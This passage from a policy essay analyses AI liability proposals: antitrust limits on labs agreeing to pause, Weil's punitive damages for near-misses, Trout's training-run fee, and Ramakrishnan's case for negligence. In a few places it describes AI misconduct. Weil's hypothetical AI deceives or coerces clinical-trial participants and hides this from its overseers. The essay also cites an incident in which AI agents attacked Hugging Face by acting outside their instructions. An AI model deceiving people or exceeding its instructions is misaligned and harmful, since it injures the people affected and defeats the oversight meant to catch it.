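Knowing that a rival is reckless is of little use to a developer that cannot stop it. Friedman suggests agreements on safety practices and outside audits. He thinks American competition law would probably allow genuine safety cooperation, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains why the doubt is greatest for agreements to slow down. Courts normally weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements, including plain agreements to produce less, without weighing benefits and harms. A formal pause risks being treated this way. Commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause work better, but evidence of them would also help a plaintiff prove that the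 companies had made a deal.

Felstead considers it safer for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would test models and trigger pauses. Even then, one developer's failed test could force another to stop, much as a direct agreement would. A court might also refuse to consider safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

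Antitrust authorities are more relaxed about developers sharing technical information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former officials think properly designed safety work needs no exemption. A 2014 policy statement set a precedent by allowing companies to share information about cyber threats. It does not settle whether AI developers may coordinate their pace or release dates. Developers would therefore probably face less legal risk in warning one another about a dangerous flaw than in agreeing to delay a model until someone fixed it.

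Even talking about a slowdown carries legal risk. In September 2026, subscribers to four AI services sued the developers, alleging that their public statements supporting a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about cooperation to slow or coordinate releases. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome official guidance, such as Department of Justice letters reviewing a plan in advance.

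#### Keeping out poorer rivals

There is good reason to be wary of an exemption. Suppose C can pay only $50 billion, A and B can still pay $300 billion each, and A and B must cover whatever C cannot pay. If C's system causes a catastrophe, A owes $275 billion. If B's system does, A owes $250 billion, because C can contribute only $50 billion. A's expected bill rises from $6 billion to $8.25 billion.

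If C left the industry, A's bill would fall back to $6 billion, so A would save $2.25 billion by driving out a poor rival. That is nine times what A would save if an equally rich rival halved its risk. C's exit might be justified if its work is worth less than the harm it adds, but A would want C gone even if C were unusually useful.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, already suspects large AI companies of wanting such an advantage. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he objected to companies asking for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from challengers.

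Cooperation can also reduce safety. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Developers would gain nothing from agreeing to take too little care if together they paid for all the harm they caused. But with $50 billion each, they would bear only a quarter of the expected harm, so they could profit from such an agreement at the public's expense.

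#### Insurance between rivals

Friedman also suggests that AI developers could insure one another through mutual companies that they own, as many large American law firms do even though they compete for clients. Members that take more precautions could get better coverage, and riskier members could pay higher contributions. This arrangement might give developers some leverage.

A mutual could inspect its members as a condition of coverage, which Friedman's basic rule does not provide for. But a developer that disliked the conditions could stay out and risk bankruptcy. Its rivals would still have to cover its unpaid damages, because the law would not let them expel it from the underlying scheme.

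### Racing instead of restraining

Suppose A can move ahead by adding half a percentage point of risk. This raises expected harm by $3 billion, but A's bill rises by only $2.1 billion, even if the formula follows risk exactly. Ordinary liability would charge A $1.5 billion for the same decision. Friedman's rule therefore makes racing more expensive, but still too cheap, even before we count the contest incentive.

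A's decision adds $0.45 billion to what each of its rivals owes. B could spend money trying to restrain A, but it would save at most that much. B could instead speed up too. Adding half a point of risk to match A would raise B's bill by another $2.25 billion, so B would do this whenever keeping up was worth more than that.

Keeping up could easily be worth more than $2.25 billion to B. Clubic reports that Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially for stock market listings in the summer of 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. For a company that size, $2.25 billion is less than a quarter of one percent of its value. If falling behind would cost B even one percent of its value, B would do better to race. This counts against Friedman's expectation that shared liability would make developers restrain one another.

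## Two proposals to charge each developer for its own risk

Sharing a failed developer's damages among its rivals does little good if all of them together cannot pay. Two proposals from 2024 avoid this problem by charging each developer for the risk its own systems create, before any catastrophe happens. Weil would add the charge to the damages for smaller accidents, while Trout would collect it as a fee when a developer trains a new model.

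### Punitive damages for near-misses

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. The drug then makes 100 participants ill. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so the ordinary damages come to $10 million.

The developer was lucky that the system revealed itself early, since it might have stayed hidden until it could do far more damage. Suppose the jury decides that deploying it carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is then $2 billion. Weil would add this sum to the award as punitive damages, which go beyond what the victims lost. Each participant would receive an extra $20 million.

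He would do this only for harms too large for a developer or its insurer to pay. In a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says that insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion, although his paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and raise it for any developer that could show it had more coverage.

American courts would have to change their rules first. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the ordinary damages, such as the multiple of 200 in Weil's example. Weil thinks state courts have the power to make the change, but he prefers legislation because developers need to know the rule before they decide what to build.

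### Dividing by the chance of a near-miss

An award of $2 billion charges the developer for the full expected harm only if the lawsuit was certain. If there was a 10 percent chance that a near-miss would occur and lead to a lawsuit, the developer's expected bill when it deployed the system was only $200 million. The award would have to be $20 billion to raise that to $2 billion. In general, if the expected harm is *N* and the probability of such a lawsuit is *q*, the award should be *N*/*q*.

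Without the division, a developer saves as much by avoiding near-misses as by avoiding catastrophes. The table shows how much the developer would save in expected punitive damages.

| What the developer does | Catastrophic harm prevented | Saving if the award is *N* | Saving if the award is *N*/*q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Halves the risk of catastrophe** | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $1 billion |
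| **Halves the chance of a near-miss only** | None | $0.1 billion | None |

Weil's longer paper is *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He explains its calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Each plaintiff would receive

*N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*)

Here *CP* is the plaintiff's ordinary damages and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. With a 10 percent chance of $10 million in injuries, *CT* is $1 million. One participant's $100,000 in damages is a tenth of *CT*, so each participant receives a tenth of $2 billion, and all 100 together receive $20 billion. The formula therefore divides by *q* in effect, although *q* does not appear in it.

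But Weil then says that finding *CT* only requires estimating how much compensable harm the system "has actually done". That would be $10 million, which brings the total award back down to $2 billion. His examples leave out the division too. In one, a system creates a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, and the awards add up to a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy. Weil's stated goal is for the developer to expect to pay for all the harm it expects to cause. To meet that goal, *CT* has to be the harm expected at deployment, which is also when he would measure *N*.

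The second fraction makes punitive damages larger for the kinds of injury whose prevention most reduces the risk of catastrophe. *EP* measures how much the risk falls when a developer prevents the kind of injury in question, and *EA* is the average over all kinds. If precautions that halve the injuries also halve the risk of catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2. Suppose half of a developer's expected injuries come from deception, with an *EP* of 1, and half from clerical errors, with an *EP* of 0.2. *EA* is then 0.6, and a dollar of injury from deception brings five times as much in punitive damages as a dollar of injury from a clerical error.

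### When near-misses are rare

Dividing by a small *q* can produce an award larger than the developer can pay. A developer with $50 billion could pay a $20 billion award, but if *q*, the chance of a near-miss, were 2 percent, the correct award would be $100 billion. That developer would pay too little whenever *q* was below 4 percent. In the running example, where each developer creates a 1 percent chance of a $600 billion loss, *q* would have to be at least 12 percent for a developer with $50 billion to pay the full award.

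A developer could also deliberately push *q* below that level. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate warning shots without making catastrophe much less likely. He proposes putting heavy weight on *EP* in response. That helps when some accidents are more revealing than others, but not when a developer can suppress the revealing ones.

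Weil accepts that his method cannot deter a catastrophe that smaller accidents are unlikely to precede, though he sees no strong reason to expect catastrophes of this kind. The evidence so far is mixed. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a fairly clear warning about AI systems that act outside their instructions. It is harder to think of a case of helping a terrorist build a biological weapon that would do only small, compensable harm.

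Juries would also have to estimate the risk of a harm that didn't happen. Weil says on AXRP that their estimates can be rough as long as they are not biased, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average. This is true only if the developer can pay the highest awards. If juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $90 billion, the average award is $50 billion, but a developer with $50 billion can't pay all of the larger award, so it expects to pay only $30 billion on average.

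Trout adds that liability for correlated accidents would send developers a noisy signal, and that they might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Weil's partial answer is to require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. The insurer would have to estimate the risk in advance, and the developer would start paying for it through premiums as soon as it deployed the system.

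### A fee for each training run

Trout proposes that the government insure AI developers against damages too large for private insurers. Any developer that trained a model using more than a certain amount of "effective compute" would have to join the program and pay a fee for each training run. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently the developer's algorithms use it.

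A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be. About once a year, it would survey experts, including independent scientists, insurers and the developers themselves, on how likely those disasters are. It would typically ask for the probability of a particular disaster within a given period if somebody trains a model with a given amount of computation.

Experts might answer carelessly or lie, so Trout would pay them according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method devised by Dražen Prelec. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30 percent of the experts put the risk above 1 percent, but the group predicted that only 20 percent would, those 30 percent earn a bonus.

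This favors honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who privately believes the risk is high will expect more people to share that view than the group predicts, and so will expect the honest answer to score best. But this works only if the expert believes most others are honest too.

Developers pay the fees, so they have an incentive to report low risks. Trout suggests either making the rewards large enough to outweigh this incentive or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second option, developers could still lower everyone's fees by agreeing to give low estimates. Trout expects such an agreement to break down because each developer could raise its rivals' fees by breaking it. But in a race, the same motive could lead a developer to exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models. Trout's main safeguard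 is to have independent experts greatly outnumber the developers. He would also fine colluders and reward whistleblowers.

### How close the fee comes to a Pigouvian charge

Trout says his program can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax. The fee equals the expected harm from the training run, if the estimates are right. The developer has to pay it whether or not a catastrophe follows, and a developer that can't afford it can't train the model, so no developer can avoid the charge by going bankrupt.

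However, Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute. He criticizes the indemnity fees that American nuclear plants paid because the fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to be more careful about anything else. The same objection applies to a fee based only on compute.

Suppose three developers train models of the same size. Each model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $600 billion loss, so each developer pays a $6 billion fee. One developer then halves its risk with better safeguards but uses as much compute as before. At the next survey, experts see that the average model of that size now has a 0.83 percent risk, and the fee falls to $5 billion for everyone. The careful developer saves $1 billion by preventing $3 billion of expected harm, which is the same dilution as under a fixed one-third share.

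Trout mentions individualized fees. If the experts rated each developer's safeguards separately, the careful developer would pay $3 billion and the dilution would disappear. But the experts would have to know a lot about each company and estimate the risk before training had finished. A fee set at that point also cannot reflect what the developer does later, such as releasing the model's weights.

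### Own risk is not always added risk

Both proposals require an estimate of the absolute level of each developer's risk, whereas proportional risk-share liability requires only the ratios between developers' risks. If experts overestimate the risk tenfold, a fee that should be $6 billion becomes $60 billion. Weil replies that any attempt to reduce AI risk relies, at least implicitly, on an estimate of its size, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how a system failed.

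In return, developers no longer pay for what their rivals do. A court doesn't need to compare the danger of competing models or work out which one caused a catastrophe, although it must still trace the near-miss to a developer. This is more a practical advantage than an improvement in incentives, because a share that falls with a developer's own risk already rewards care properly when the total risk is the sum of each developer's risk.

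When risks do not add, charging for a developer's own risk can be better or worse than charging a share. In the earlier example, two developers' systems each have a 50 percent chance of failing, and a catastrophe would cost $600 billion. Suppose one developer halves its risk. The own-risk charge here covers every catastrophe that the developer's failure would be enough to cause or would help cause.

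| | Harm prevented | Saving under the share rule | Saving under an own-risk charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One failure is enough** | $75 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion |
| **Both must fail** | $75 billion | $50 billion | $75 billion |

If both systems must fail to cause a catastrophe, the own-risk charge exactly equals the harm a developer adds. If one failure is enough, the charge exceeds that harm, by even more than the share rule's charge does, because it doesn't account for the chance that the other system would have caused the catastrophe anyway. When each system's risk is 1 percent, the excess hardly matters, because the developer saves $3 billion by preventing $2.97 billion of harm.

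Neither Weil nor Trout says how to treat redundant risk. The survey could estimate how much danger a new model adds to the danger from existing models, which would correct the overcharge. But then two developers whose models could cause the same catastrophe might both pay nothing, like the two developers that each wait for the other to install a filter.

### A reason not to look for danger

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage developers from investigating their own risks. Test results can help victims prove that a model caused the harm. They can also show that the developer knew about the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of drugs and cars have the same incentive not to investigate, but regulators require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is especially serious for AI because society depends on developers to discover how dangerous their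 own systems are.

His argument applies especially to a charge based on measured risk, since a bad test result would raise the charge directly. How much such a charge discourages testing depends on what a court or expert panel assumes about an untested system. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 0.1 percent or a 0.3 percent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. A test would reveal which, and the developer could then spend $0.5 billion to reduce the higher risk to the lower one. The table shows the developer's expected cost, including the charge, if the test is free.

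| Risk assumed for an untested system | Cost without testing | Cost with testing |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | $1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| **0.2%** | $2 billion | $1.25 billion |
| **0.3%** | $3 billion | $1.25 billion |

The developer has a reason to avoid testing only if others presume an untested system is safe. Weil's formula partly guards against this, because it uses the risk a reasonable person would have estimated from the information the developer had or should have had. A jury could therefore count missing tests against the developer, but only if it knew which tests were missing.

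Ramakrishnan suggests legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harms or to hire independent investigators. He also suggests making directors personally liable if the company had no independent investigators before a catastrophe. He doubts these measures would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but he now wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks under independent supervision, because highly dangerous capabilities have begun to emerge.

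Trout's survey would pay developers for good information about risk in general, and it would let them share their conclusions without revealing sensitive details. A developer that found a flaw in its own model would still have a reason to keep quiet, because its fee would go up if the other experts heard about it.

### Negligence and bankruptcy

Weil's longer paper, now called *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, and a manuscript from July 2026 argues for strict liability. One of his arguments is that victims would struggle to prove negligence. They would have to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury, which may be impossible with a system as opaque as an AI model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear.

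He prefers negligence partly because it can work better when a developer might go bankrupt. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety program costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1 percent. The table, which extends his example, shows the developer's total expected cost under four rules.

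| Program | Strict liability | Negligence, advanced program required | Negligence, comprehensive program required | Full charge in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic** | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| **Advanced** | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| **Comprehensive** | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program, because it can never lose more than $5 billion. A negligence rule can lead it to choose the advanced program, as Ramakrishnan says. But if the court demands the comprehensive program, which is best for society, the developer does better by choosing the basic program and risking bankruptcy. Only the advance charge leads it to choose the comprehensive program, and it would need to raise $200 million to pay the fee.

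### Benefits to people outside the company

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all the harm they do to others, even though they don't collect all the benefits. Suppose a medical feature would earn a developer $10 million, give patients and doctors another $50 million in benefits, and cause $30 million in expected harm. Releasing it would make society $30 million better off. But a developer that had to pay for the harm would lose $20 million, so it would withhold the feature. Under negligence, a court could find the release reasonable, and the developer would owe nothing.

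Weil answers that the government should reward the benefits with subsidies, such as grants, tax credits and prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks on others for free. He adds that liability mostly encourages safety measures if developers can reduce the danger without giving up much of the benefit.

A subsidy would solve the problem Ramakrishnan describes only if it depended on releasing the feature. A developer that received $50 million whatever it did would still withhold the feature. But no agency could calculate the right subsidy for every use of a general-purpose model. Ramakrishnan thinks such a scheme is unlikely to pass soon, and that courts should not impose strict liability in the meantime.

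He is more convincing about everyday features than about catastrophes, because Weil would apply the extra charge only to uninsurable risks, and a developer can often reduce those without withholding a medical feature. The disagreement matters more when the only way to reduce the risk is to slow down. Weil says he wants developers to be as cautious as if they owned the world, but an owner would also count the benefits of faster progress. If releasing a model a month earlier adds $3 billion of expected harm and brings outsiders $1 billion of benefits, the right net charge is $2 billion. Charging the full $3 billion would make the developer too slow, at least if it had no rivals.

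### What the charges leave of the race

Weil concedes that an arms race between developers may be a separate problem that making them pay for harm does not fully solve. Gan's model supports this point, since much of the danger remained even when each developer counted all the hazard it added. Weil suggests that antitrust exemptions and international coordination may also be needed. Developers could also move to countries with weaker liability laws. Weil thinks a treaty to enforce foreign judgments would help, but he isn't sure that the United States and China would agree to one.

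Near-miss damages might even make a race worse for a while. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a ruinous judgment may gamble on further risky projects to earn enough to survive. A $20 billion award could put a smaller developer in that position while it was still building new systems. Trout's fee would avoid this, because the developer would have to pay the fee for each training run before gambling on the result.
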